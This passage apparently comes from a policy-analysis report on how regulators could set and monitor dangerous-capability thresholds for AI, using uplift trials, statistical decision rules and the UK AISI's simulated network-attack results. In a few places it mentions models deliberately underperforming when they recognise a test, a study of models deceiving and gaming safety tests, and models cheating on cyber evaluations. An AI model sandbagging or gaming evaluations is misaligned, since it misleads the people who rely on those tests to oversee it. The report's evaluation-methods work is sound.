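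In an uplift trial, how much of a model's capability is elicited depends partly on the participants. Vaccaro and colleagues list participants' familiarity with the model, the tools around it and the computing power it can use among the factors that affect uplift. They recommend adding a third set of results, from the model doing the task alone. If Opus 4.6 matched Opus 4.5 when working alone but its users did worse than Opus 4.5's users, the cause would probably be how people used it.

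The remaining explanation is a real loss of ability. A general decline in biological ability is implausible, because Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on several other biology tests. It scored 0.603 on creative-biology questions, up from 0.524, and crossed the lower thresholds on all six computational-biology tasks, compared with three for Opus 4.5. A narrow decline is possible, since its score on a long virology task fell from 0.845 to 0.79.

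Some newer models really are weaker at dangerous tasks. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi attributes that model's relative weakness on cyber attacks and biological threats partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. Anthropic also released Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model that did not advance the company's overall capabilities. Lower scores from such models are unsurprising, and plotting the scores by release date makes a difference in size or training look like a reversal of progress.

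Chance and unequal time seem the most likely explanations for Opus 4.6's lower score. Anthropic could check by running all three Opus models in one trial, with random assignment, equal time, a shared control group and graders who don't know which model each person used. If the gap disappeared, the earlier drop would be weak evidence about the models. If it persisted, testing the models without human users would help distinguish a loss of ability from poor use, and disguising the task would help distinguish it from test recognition.

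### Why there may be no single crossing point

Suppose four successive models have uplifts of 1.6, 1.9, 1.7 and 2.1, and the line is at 1.85. The series crosses the line three times, rising above it with model 2, falling below it with model 3 and rising above it again with model 4.

Each model is still clearly above or below the line, but the regulator can no longer identify a single point in the series at which danger begins. If scores always rose, a regulator who found model 2 above the line could require safeguards for every later model without testing them, and one who found model 3 below the line could clear every earlier model. Here, both inferences would be wrong. The same problem arises when models are ordered by size or training compute.

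The fall in scores also weakens the case for placing a line at a jump. A line in the middle of a large jump normally has no scores near it. Here the largest jump is from 1.7 to 2.1, which puts the line at 1.9, exactly what model 2 scored.

Anthropic's scores on the long virology task have crossed its threshold of 0.80 in both directions. Each score is the best of five attempts, and Anthropic treats a score above the threshold as evidence that a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

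| Model | Score | Above 0.80? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.89 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.845 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.81 | Yes |

Anthropic described Opus 4.6's score of 0.79 as at the threshold and applied the corresponding safeguards anyway. A regulator with a strict numerical rule would have had to exempt the model or explain why the rule did not apply. It is also easy to overlook that a newer model scored lower. The card for Opus 4.5 describes its 0.845 as exceeding Sonnet 4.5's 0.89.

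### Four rules for falling scores

A regulator could respond to falling scores in several ways:

- **Latest score:** require safeguards for a new model if its own score is above the line.
- **Highest so far:** require them if this model or any earlier one has scored above the line.
- **Fitted curve:** fit the closest curve that never falls, and require safeguards where it is above the line.
- **Lasting rise:** find the first model from which every score in the series stays above the line, and require safeguards from there.

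To fit the third kind of curve, an analyst goes through the scores in order and averages any neighbouring scores that are in the wrong order, repeating this until no score is lower than the one before it. In the invented series, averaging the scores of models 2 and 3 gives fitted scores of 1.6, 1.8, 1.8 and 2.1.

The next table shows which models would need safeguards as each result arrives, if the regulator updates its decisions about earlier models too.

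| Rule | After model 2 | After model 3 | After model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest score | 2 | 2 | 2 and 4 |
| Highest so far | 2 | 2 and 3 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Fitted curve | 2 | None | 4 |
| Lasting rise | 2 | None | 4 |

Under the latest-score rule, one low result is enough to exempt a dangerous model. If model 3 has a true uplift of 1.9 and its trial has a standard error of 0.15, it has a 37 per cent chance of scoring below 1.85. The rule is more appropriate when the developer can show that the model is different, for instance because it was trained without dangerous material.

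The highest-so-far rule has the opposite weakness. If one model scores above the line by chance, every later model must have safeguards, and this becomes more likely as more models are tested. If every model has a true uplift of 1.7, with the same standard error, each has a 16 per cent chance of scoring above the line. The chance that at least one scores above it is 50 per cent after four models and 82 per cent after ten.

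Fitting a curve makes better use of the data if ability never really falls and the variation is just chance. However, it lets developers remove the safeguards on model 2 because model 3 scored poorly, even though model 2 is as capable as before and may already be in public use. The outcome also depends on how much weight each trial gets. If the trial of model 2 had four times as many participants as the trial of model 3, a weighted average would be 1.86 instead of 1.80, and both models would need safeguards.

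Waiting for a lasting rise protects against isolated high scores, but the regulator can't know whether a rise will last. Under this rule, model 2 counts as the start of a lasting rise until model 3 scores lower. Model 4 now counts as the start of another, but nobody has tested model 5, and a lower score there would change that too. The regulator could wait for a second high score before acting, but model 4 would then go without safeguards for a whole generation.

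As with margins, the choice among these rules depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, which favours using the highest score to date as the default. A developer could then get an exemption for a newer model by showing, in a side-by-side trial, that it is less capable than the model that crossed the line. This would also limit the effect of a lucky score, since retesting the earlier model could show that it had never been above the line.

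On Anthropic's critical-failure results, the choice of line would have mattered more than the choice of rule. Fewer failures mean a more capable model, so models cross the line from above. The fitted curve gives Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 their average, 6.1 failures. All four rules first require safeguards at Mythos Preview with the original line of 4.5 failures, but none does with the revised line of 1.8.

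### Bracketing a crossing

A regulator can also report a range that contains the crossing. Yang and Wang do something similar for the point where models start to reject impossible designs. They know each beam's true collapse load, so they can set problems at exact distances beyond it. Their "model-free bracket" summarises the number of rejections at each distance without fitting a curve. They present it as a description of the results and warn that it is not a confidence interval.

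Claude Fable 5.1's results show that a bracket found on one problem set may not hold on another. On one closely spaced set of beam problems, the model rejected none of the six loads that were 0.03 per cent above the limit and all six that were 0.1 per cent above, so the crossing on that set lies between those two distances. On the main set, it missed one of the 12 beams that were at least 3 per cent above the limit. If the crossing is defined as the level above which the model catches every flaw, that one miss moves it from below 0.1 per cent to at least 3 per cent. Yang and Wang therefore do not treat the sharp step as a general threshold.

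The miss may be partly due to the wording of the problems. The main set did not state which of two beam sections determined the strength at the middle support, and every beam that Fable 5.1 missed would be possible if the stronger section determined it. A rule that requires unbroken success is very sensitive to such flaws in the test.

Such a rule is cautious for a desirable ability, because a model gets credit only for reliable performance, but lenient for a dangerous one, because a model that succeeds intermittently can already do harm. A safety regulator should therefore record both the first and the last upward crossing. In the invented series, the first lies between models 1 and 2, and the last between models 3 and 4. Safeguards would begin at the first crossing, and more testing would be needed between the first and the last.

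### Controlling risk without a rising curve

Learn Then Test, a statistical method developed by Angelopoulos and colleagues, needs no crossing point because it tests each candidate separately. The analyst assumes that a candidate's risk is above the limit and clears the candidate only if the data make that assumption implausible. As in the search for a break between scores, each test must meet a stricter standard when there are several, so that the chance of wrongly clearing even one candidate stays below a chosen level.

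Suppose a regulator wants to clear only models that succeed at a harmful task less than 5 per cent of the time, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of wrongly clearing at least one of four models. The simplest correction for running four tests allows each a quarter of that chance, or 1.25 per cent. In 200 independent attempts, a model with a true success rate of exactly 5 per cent has a 0.9 per cent chance of three or fewer successes and a 2.6 per cent chance of four or fewer. The regulator therefore clears models with at most three successes. If the four models succeed 2, 9, 3 and 14 times, it clears models 1 and 3 but not models 2 and 4. The method does not require the cleared models to be consecutive, so the regulator can clear model 3 without clearing model 2.

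Testing more models makes each one harder to clear. With ten models, each could succeed at most twice and still be cleared. The method also gives no information about an untested model that falls between two cleared ones.

*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies Learn Then Test to a different problem. Misleading material in a prompt can make a language model's answers worse, and stopping the calculation before the final layers can reduce the damage. The researchers had to choose how confident the model should be before it stopped. The risk did not rise or fall steadily with that confidence level, so they could not use methods that assume it does.

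The version they used requires losses between 0 and 1. Theirs ran from −1 to 1, because they compared errors with and without the added material, and helpful material gave negative values. Earlier work had replaced negative losses with zero, which discards the evidence of benefit. Wynn and colleagues instead rescaled both the losses and the limit. If losses run from *a* to *b* and the limit is *ε*, the new limit is

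(*ε* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*)

An uplift trial would need a similar adjustment. The ratio that Anthropic reports has no upper bound and becomes infinite if the control group scores zero. An analyst could instead use the difference between the two groups' scores, which always lies between −1 and 1 when scores range from 0 to 1. A limit of 0.30 on the difference would become 0.65 after rescaling to the range 0 to 1.

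Learn Then Test also assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same distribution as those the model will meet in use. Attackers choose their own tasks and methods, so the assumption is doubtful for misuse. The method would also clear a model that recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, with the same stated confidence as for one that lacked the ability.

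## Placing a line before any jump has been seen

All the rules so far need results from models near the line. A regulator who wants safeguards ready in time doesn't have those results, and waiting for a jump means acting after a model has made it. The performance curve may be smooth, or its jump may still be ahead. In either case, the regulator has to base the line on something else, such as a chosen success rate, a limit on harm or an earlier sign of progress.

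### When the scores suggest no particular line

Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, tested 11 language models for deception, gaming of safety tests and similar behaviour. Each model faced 1,052 invented scenarios. In one, an AI system had to write the readiness report on the system that would replace it. Another language model checked each answer against a weighted list of warning signs, which produced a score from 0 to 1. A scenario counted as a detection if its score was above a cut-off, normally 0.3. The table shows three models' detection rates at different cut-offs.

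| Model | Cut-off 0.1 | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 48.2% | 14.5% | 2.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 89.6% | 70.5% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.4% | 72.7% | 49.7% |

Raising the cut-off can never raise the detection rate, because any score above the new cut-off was also above the old one. The rates could have fallen in a step, but they fell smoothly. If the answers had split into harmless ones scoring near 0 and dangerous ones near 0.8, the rates would have stayed flat in between, and any cut-off in the flat stretch would have given the same result. Kumarage and colleagues conclude that choosing a cut-off is "inherently normative", meaning a value judgement about how much risk to accept. They chose 0.3 partly because it separated the models best, which is a good reason when ranking models but not when deciding which need safeguards.

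The horizontal axis here is the scoring cut-off, not model capability, so the study does not show whether such behaviour appears gradually or abruptly as models improve. Two of its figures for GLM-5 also seem inconsistent. It reports that 2.9 per cent of the model's scores exceed 0.5, but the 95th percentile is 0.714, so at least 5 per cent should. The two figures may come from different sets of scores.

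### Fixing the success rate

Irregular, an AI security company, measures a model's capability by the difficulty at which its success rate crosses a preset value, such as 10 per cent. Testers group tasks by difficulty and plot the success rate for each group. The curve usually starts near 100 per cent, drops through a middle range and ends near zero. This method gives a single number even when the curve is smooth.

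Analysts separately work out what an attacker would need from a model. Several combinations of skills may be enough for the same attack, and Irregular counts a model as posing the risk if it has any one of them. Its example is an autonomous attack on a large corporate network. A model that can only write targeted phishing emails is irrelevant to that threat, but the risk changes dramatically if the model also knows the basics of exploiting flaws and moving between machines.

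Here are two invented models, with difficulty measured by how long a skilled person would need for the task:

| Model | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 85% | 60% | 30% | 6% | 0% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 25% | 5% |

Interpolating between the tested points puts the task length at which the success rate crosses 10 per cent at about 14 hours for A and 27 hours for B. A regulator who had set a line at 20 hours before either model existed would require safeguards for B but not A, even if neither curve had a jump.

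The chosen success rate affects which model looks more dangerous. At 50 per cent, A reaches about 5 hours and B 4, so the order reverses. The rate should therefore come from the risk model and be lower for attackers who can retry. With 20 independent attempts, a success rate of 3.4 per cent per attempt gives an even chance of at least one success.

Toxicologists have faced a similar problem in setting safe doses. For decades they relied on the highest dose at which an experiment showed no statistically significant harm. That dose has to be one the researchers happened to test. If harm starts at 35 milligrams, an experiment with doses of 10, 30 and 100 will probably give 30, and one with doses of 10 and 100 will give 10.

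With this method, a smaller experiment can also make a higher dose appear to have no effect. If each group has 10 animals and no untreated animals fall ill, at least 4 treated animals have to fall ill for a standard one-sided test to find a significant difference. A dose that made 3 out of 10 animals ill could therefore count as having no observed effect. With 50 animals in each group, 5 illnesses are enough for a significant difference.

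Toxicologists now often prefer the benchmark dose. They fit a curve to all the results and read off the dose that produces a chosen response, commonly harm to an extra 10 per cent of animals. To be cautious, they use the lower end of the confidence interval for that dose. A small experiment gives a wide interval and usually a lower dose, so poor data lead to more caution.

An AI regulator would repeat the older method's mistake by placing a line just above the most capable model that had never completed a dangerous task. Suppose the true success rate is 10 per cent at a capability score of 118 and 12 per cent at 120. In ten attempts, the model at 120 has a 28 per cent chance of failing every time, and the line would then go above 120. In forty attempts, that chance is below 1 per cent. A developer who tests less would therefore tend to get a more lenient line. The regulator could instead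 fit a curve to the results from all the models and estimate the score at which success reaches 10 per cent. A line set at the lower confidence limit of that score would usually be stricter when there were fewer attempts.

Curve fitting is much less reliable beyond the range of the data. In the earlier example where harm jumps at a score of 62, a smooth curve fitted to models that score up to 60 would miss the jump. A benchmark dose is also not a safe dose, so toxicologists usually divide it by a safety factor, often 100, before deciding how much exposure to allow. AI has no established equivalent of this factor, and a 10 per cent success rate could be tolerable or disastrous depending on how many people attempt the attack and how much damage each success does.

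### Working back from a limit on harm

To take those differences into account, a regulator can start with the amount of harm it will accept and calculate the ability that would produce it. For one type of attack,

expected annual harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm from a success. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and each success costs $10 million, expected harm is $10 billion multiplied by *P*. A limit of $500 million then puts the line at a success rate of 5 per cent. To find the harm that AI adds, analysts do the calculation with and without AI, subtract one from the other, and add up the differences across all types of attack.

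Anterola and colleagues apply this formula to ten types of cyber attack, from phishing to the compromise of national systems, for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they start from 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and do $4 million of harm each. They assume that public access to the model would add 5,000 attempts and that 60 per cent of these would succeed, a figure taken from the model's results on a simulated network. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

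The total across all ten types of attack is $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues compare it with a reference of $1 billion, taken from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB-53. The comparison is loose, because the law's figure applies to a single incident and most of the $67.9 billion comes from large numbers of small crimes.

The estimate depends heavily on who can use the model. It also scales with the baseline, the total annual damage from cybercrime without AI. The paper uses a baseline of $500 billion from earlier research, which gave a 90 per cent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The table shows the added harm in billions of dollars a year.

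| Access to the model | Baseline $100 billion | Baseline $500 billion | Baseline $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public access through the developer's servers | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| The same, with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted users only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Developer's staff only | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

Public access exceeds the $1 billion reference even at the lowest baseline, so the tenfold range does not affect that comparison. The other inputs are a bigger concern because most are the researchers' own assumptions. They divided the $500 billion among the ten types of attack so the parts would add up to the total, and they cite no source for how far vetting users would reduce harm. They describe the result as a first-pass calibration rather than a forecast.

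Some of these assumptions could make the estimate too high. It leaves out AI that helps defenders. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from the more common attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. The success rate for attacks on large companies is also doubtful. When Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimated success rates for each stage of such an attack, they got 8.4 per cent instead of 60, and they do not resolve the discrepancy. Using 8.4 per cent would lower the total to about $52 billion. The estimate could also be too low, because they assume that AI adds between 2 and 20 per cent more attempts, depending on the type of attack, and fully automated attackers might make many times more.

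What capability line would a $1 billion limit give? With the paper's figures, the added harm from public access, in billions of dollars, is

49.9 + 30*P*

where *P* is the model's rate of full success on the simulated network. The 49.9 comes almost entirely from phishing, fraud, simple malware and ransomware against smaller firms, and it is there even when *P* is zero. No success rate on this test is low enough to meet the limit, since a model that never finishes the simulated attack already exceeds it about fiftyfold. A line at the first full success would therefore come much too late for a regulator who accepted these numbers and the $1 billion limit.

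The regulator could apply the limit only to the two types of attack that depend on *P*, ransomware and data theft at large companies. The line would then be at a success rate of 3.3 per cent, and testers would need 89 straight failures to rule out a rate that high with 95 per cent confidence. However, the formula assumes that a model with no full successes adds nothing to these two types of attack. This assumption is probably too optimistic, because a skilled criminal could take over where the model gets stuck. It also accounts for part of the rise in estimated harm at the first full success.

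Alternatively, the regulator could limit access. Safeguards would then have to cut the harm to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access ($1 billion divided by $67.9 billion). Anterola and colleagues offer this as a target for auditors and do not claim that any existing vetting system meets it.

For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to produce a number. They assign no values to the frequency of attacks or the harm from each, and model only the chance of success, by multiplying the chances at successive stages. It is easy to underestimate this chance by overlooking alternative ways to complete a stage. If an attacker has two independent ways, with chances of 10 and 20 per cent, the chance that at least one works is 28 per cent.

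Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, suggest combining such uncertain inputs in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables leading into it. Analysts can put test results, incident data and expert opinion into one network and update the whole estimate when new evidence arrives.

A very small network shows how this works. Suppose analysts think there is a 30 per cent chance that a model can run convincing phishing campaigns by itself. They expect $20 billion of harm a year if it can and $2 billion if it can't, so the expected harm is $7.4 billion. The model then passes a test that a capable model passes 80 per cent of the time and an incapable one 20 per cent. The chance that it is capable rises to 63 per cent, and the expected harm to $13.4 billion. If the limit is $10 billion, the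 test result puts the model over it.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing but do not propose a definitive threshold. They mainly criticize company thresholds for typically lacking a basis in specific threat models. Even a numerical threshold can have this weakness. Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, sets a critical level partly at a tenfold fall in a malicious expert's cost of discovering new zero-day flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. That figure alone doesn't indicate how much harm would follow. A Bayesian network would require analysts to state how the lower cost would lead to harm, but the final estimate will still be a guess if they guess the probabilities.

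### Setting an early-warning line

A regulator who cannot estimate harm well can still look for a measure that rises before models fully succeed. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps in the attack on the simulated network, and Opus 4.6 an average of 16. Neither model completed the whole attack. If the early-warning line had been set at 14 steps, Opus 4.6 would have crossed it in February 2026, two months before the first models completed the attack.

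Choosing 14 is easy in hindsight, but to choose a line in advance, the regulator needs to know how quickly scores are rising and how much notice developers need. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks apart, so the average rose by roughly two steps a month. If safeguards take four months to build and tests run every two months, developers need up to six months' notice, or about 12 steps at that rate. If the regulator expected full success to become a serious possibility at 20 steps, the warning line would be at 8, and Opus 4.5 would already have crossed it.

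A line this low will produce false alarms, so crossing it should have fairly light consequences, such as more frequent tests and work on safeguards that the developer may not need yet. Like any such margin, the line also fails if progress jumps, for example from 7 steps to 21 between one model and the next.

Even with steady progress, testers may miss the point at which an AI model crosses the line. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models mathematically how testing effort affects the chance of detecting a crossing. It places all dangers on a single scale and orders the tests by the level of danger each can detect. Testers estimate an AI model's danger from the positive test with the highest level. The paper assumes that tests give no false alarms, so this estimate can be too low but never too high.

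If *L* is the line, *y* is the model's true level of danger, and *k* is the sensitivity of the tests between them, the chance that testers have still not noticed the crossing is

*e*<sup>−*k*(*y* − *L*)</sup>

Only tests between the line and the model's true level can show that it has crossed the line. A positive result on a test below the line does not show this, and the model cannot produce a positive result on a test above its own level.

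Bova and colleagues measure danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and compare intensive testing with light testing, which is a quarter as sensitive. All their numbers are illustrative. The table gives the chance that testers still haven't detected the crossing after danger has reached 10. It also gives the average delay when they do detect it, measured in the time danger takes to rise by one point.

| Line and testing | Intensive: chance of missing | Intensive: delay | Light: chance of missing | Light: delay |
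|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line at 5, equal testing up to 10 | Almost 0 | 0.5 | Just under 10% | 1.5 |
| Line at 5, little testing above 6 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 | 40% | 1.27 |
| Line above 6, little testing above 6 | Over 80% | About 1 | Over 80% | About 1 |

The second row shows a shorter delay than the first only because it excludes crossings that testers never detect. The last row is the most worrying for a regulator who places a line far above current models. If nobody has built good tests for that range, intensive testing at lower levels makes no difference, and a model will probably cross the line unnoticed.

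A lower line is easier to monitor because there is more testing between it and the model's eventual level. The published results match sensitivities of 2 for intensive testing, 0.5 for light testing and 0.1 where there is little testing. At those sensitivities, if testing is light up to 6 and there is little above it, moving the line from 5 to 3 would reduce the chance of missing the crossing from about 41 per cent to about 15 per cent.

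Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests just above the line and tests near the level of current models, and starting early because good tests take time to build. If every test were just above the line, testers would have little idea how quickly models were approaching it, and developers might cut their safety work because they saw no sign of danger. Testing only near the level of current models means the estimate falls further behind as models improve.

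These results are more useful for comparing strategies than for predicting actual delays. Bova and colleagues found it hard to infer the sensitivity of real tests from published evaluations, and they expect some of their assumptions to fail in practice. Real tests can also raise false alarms, which gives developers an excuse to ignore a true one. The paper lists motivated reasoning as a barrier to effective testing, because people close to a deadline dismiss early warnings as false positives and spend their remaining effort justifying that decision. A regulator can make warnings harder to dismiss by stating in advance what a developer must do after crossing the warning line, and what evidence would show that the alarm was false.

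## Worked case: the first completed attack on a simulated network

The step counts in the early-warning example come from The Last Ones, a simulated company network that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built to test how far models can get through an attack on their own. In April 2026, AISI reported that a model had completed the whole attack for the first time. Anterola and colleagues propose setting a threshold at that event, and enough results are public to check how well they support it.

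### The test and its results

The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking full control of it. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the network has four subnets and about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the attack. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per run. Nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* therefore draws a limited conclusion from the first completions: the model can at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to them.

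The table combines AISI's results with step averages that Anterola and colleagues collected.

| Model | Released | Average steps | Runs with 100 million tokens | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with 10 million tokens) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 10 | 0 |
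| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Results in May 2026 | – | 10 | 6 |

Mythos Preview has two results because AISI tested two versions of it. The first completed the attack in three of ten runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports six of ten for a later version. Anterola and colleagues list the six completions beside an average of 22 steps, but that average is from the first version. If it were from the later one, the six full runs would account for 192 of the 220 total steps, leaving an average of only 7 for the other four runs, far fewer than Opus 4.6 managed.

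The figures for GPT-5.5 are harder to reconcile. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's original result of two completions in ten attempts, and OpenAI published the same number. AISI's May report gives three in ten and does not explain the change.

Anterola and colleagues also list 15 failed runs for Opus 4.5 and ten for GPT-5.3-Codex, and put both models' success rates below 5 per cent. AISI ran only five attempts per model up to 100 million tokens. Five failures in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 45 per cent, so the data don't support a figure below 5 per cent.

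The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that when AISI compared models again in July, GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the test, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. Among open-weight models, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### A line at the first completion

Under the proposal, a model triggers stronger safeguards when its rate of completing the full attack is distinguishable from zero. Testers would use a fixed harness, 100 million tokens per run and a preregistered number of runs. Anterola and colleagues preferred The Last Ones to other cyber tests because it covers a whole attack and still left room for higher scores. They rejected Cybench, a widely used set of hacking challenges, because models already solve about 93 per cent of it. They acknowledge that nobody outside AISI has replicated the results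 on The Last Ones, so for now a regulator would depend on AISI alone.

They give three reasons for preferring this line to one at 5 per cent. The first, described earlier, is that a boundary between none and some is harder to dispute than a number someone has picked. The second is that no model from before 2026 had completed the attack. The third is that OpenAI and AISI independently recognised a meaningful threshold at about the point of the first completions.

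The last reason is doubtful in OpenAI's case, because the company began treating a model as High in cybersecurity in February, two months before any model completed the attack. AISI described Mythos Preview as a step up, but AISI tests models and does not set thresholds for developers.

The objection to picking a number is weaker than it looks, because the proposal also contains numbers. With ten runs, the lowest possible result above zero is 10 per cent, so a rule that triggers safeguards at any measured rate above 5 per cent would respond to the same results as a rule that triggers them at the first completion. The two rules differ only when testers make at least 20 runs.

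The number of runs is effectively part of the threshold too. Anterola and colleagues do not propose a figure, and choosing ten runs over 30 will be about as hard to defend as choosing 5 per cent.

One practical advantage of the first-completion rule is that a regulator would not have had to decide which of AISI's figures was right, because GPT-5.5 crosses the threshold whether it succeeded twice or three times.

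### How abrupt the change was

The average number of steps completed rose by 5 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and by 6 between Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview. This is steady progress, with no jump under the definition used so far. But neither Opus model ever completed the full attack, while Mythos Preview completed it in three in ten attempts.

Fisher's exact test estimates how easily chance could produce a difference between two models' completions if both had the same true rate. It takes the total number of successes as given and counts the ways they could be distributed among the runs. Suppose an older model and a newer one each make ten runs, and two of the 20 succeed. There are 190 possible pairs of successful runs. Both successes belong to the newer model in 45 of these pairs and to the older model in another 45. Chance would therefore give both successes to the same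 model 90 times in 190, so the *p*-value for such a split is 0.47.

The next table uses the test to compare each result with Opus 4.6's zero successes in ten attempts. It also gives each result's 95 per cent Clopper-Pearson interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with that result.

| Completions in 10 runs | Model | Clopper-Pearson interval | *p*-value against 0 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
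| 0 | Opus 4.6 | 0 to 31% | – |
| 2 | GPT-5.5, first report | 2.5 to 56% | 0.47 |
| 3 | GPT-5.5, later report; Mythos Preview, first version | 6.7 to 65% | 0.21 |
| 6 | Mythos Preview, later version | 26 to 88% | 0.01 |

In the results available in April, neither new model was clearly better than Opus 4.6 at finishing the attack; only the later version of Mythos Preview was. With ten runs each, a new model must complete the attack at least five times, and Opus 4.6 never, for the *p*-value to fall below 0.05.

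A regulator could reply by comparing the April models with all six models that came before Mythos Preview, not just Opus 4.6. AISI ran those six models 40 times in total at the full budget, and none succeeded. Compared with zero in 40, two completions in ten runs give a *p*-value of 0.04, and three give 0.006. This is decent evidence that the April models differ from the earlier ones as a group. But some of the 40 runs were by models that probably never had much chance, and adding more such runs would lower the *p*-value further.

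Even a very small *p*-value would be evidence only that two success rates differ, which they would also do if improvement were steady. Under the simplifying assumption used earlier for a 32-step task, that all steps are equally reliable and independent, a model that completes 16 steps on average would finish the whole task in about 22 per cent of runs, and one that completes 22 steps on average would finish it in about 46 per cent. A model with a 22 per cent success rate has a 9 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row, as Opus 4.6 did. The results therefore fit a smooth rise reasonably well.

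The steps are not equally hard, which is the best argument for a real jump. Anterola and colleagues cite earlier research on the range by Folkerts and colleagues, who found that the main bottlenecks were moving between machines and getting data out. According to AISI, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. A model that lacks one necessary skill will stop at the same step every time, and a successor that acquires the skill may complete all the remaining steps.

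AISI points out that the step counts alone don't show whether Opus 4.6 lacked a particular skill or couldn't keep a long operation going. Testers could find out by starting it at a later step, with the earlier ones already done. If it usually finished from there, a particular obstacle had been stopping it. If it still failed at scattered steps, it was more likely too unreliable for a chain of this length.

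AISI uses the two versions of Mythos Preview to illustrate that a notable jump can occur without a new model release. The first version completed the network attack three times and the later one six times, but the *p*-value is 0.37, so this improvement could easily be chance. AISI has better evidence from Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial site, which the first version never completed and the later one completed in three of ten attempts. A threshold that applied only to named releases would miss such a change, so developers would have to retest important updates as well.

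### Why the lower bound does not guard against one lucky run

Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval to be above zero so that a decision doesn't depend on a single noisy result. But a single success meets that condition, no matter how many runs there are.

The lower end of the interval is the true success rate at which a model would do at least as well as the observed result only 2.5 per cent of the time. After one success in *n* runs, that rate *p* satisfies

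1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.025, so *p* = 1 − 0.975<sup>1/*n*</sup>

This is 0.25 per cent for ten runs and 0.025 per cent for 100. It gets smaller as *n* grows but never reaches zero. Raising the confidence level by replacing 0.975 with 0.9995 still gives a number above zero. This is because a model whose true success rate is zero can never succeed, so a single genuine success proves that the rate is not zero. The condition therefore adds nothing to a rule requiring at least one completion.

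To protect against a lucky run, the regulator must require the lower end of the interval to exceed some positive rate. The table shows how many completions that would take, and how often a model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would not trigger the safeguards.

| Lower end must exceed | Completions needed in 10 | 20% model missed | Completions needed in 30 | 20% model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
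| 0 | 1 | 11% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2 | 38% | 3 | 4% |
| 5% | 3 | 68% | 5 | 26% |
| 10% | 4 | 88% | 8 | 76% |

With ten runs, the stricter rules miss too many capable models to be useful. With 30 runs, requiring the lower end to exceed 1 per cent works reasonably well. AISI puts the cost of a full run of Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at roughly $85, so 30 runs would cost about $2,550, which a large developer can easily afford.

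Setting the line at a positive rate brings back the problem that the first-completion line was meant to avoid, since someone has to justify choosing 1 per cent over 2. It also makes the disagreement over GPT-5.5 matter. If the lower end of the interval had to exceed 5 per cent, GPT-5.5 would cross the line with three completions in ten but not with two.

The regulator could choose the rate less arbitrarily by auditing past runs for false completions. A recorded completion can be false because the model exploited a fault in the simulation or the scoring software made a mistake. AISI has found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Suppose the audit shows that 2 per cent of runs are wrongly counted as completions. A model with no real ability would then record at least one completion in 18 per cent of ten-run tests. The regulator could require the lower end to exceed 2 per cent,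 which takes two completions in ten runs.

If testers can inspect every completion and confirm that it is genuine, false completions are no longer a reason to require a higher success rate. Whether a model that genuinely succeeds once in 100 attempts is dangerous enough to need safeguards then depends on the risk model.

### Why the computing budget has to be fixed

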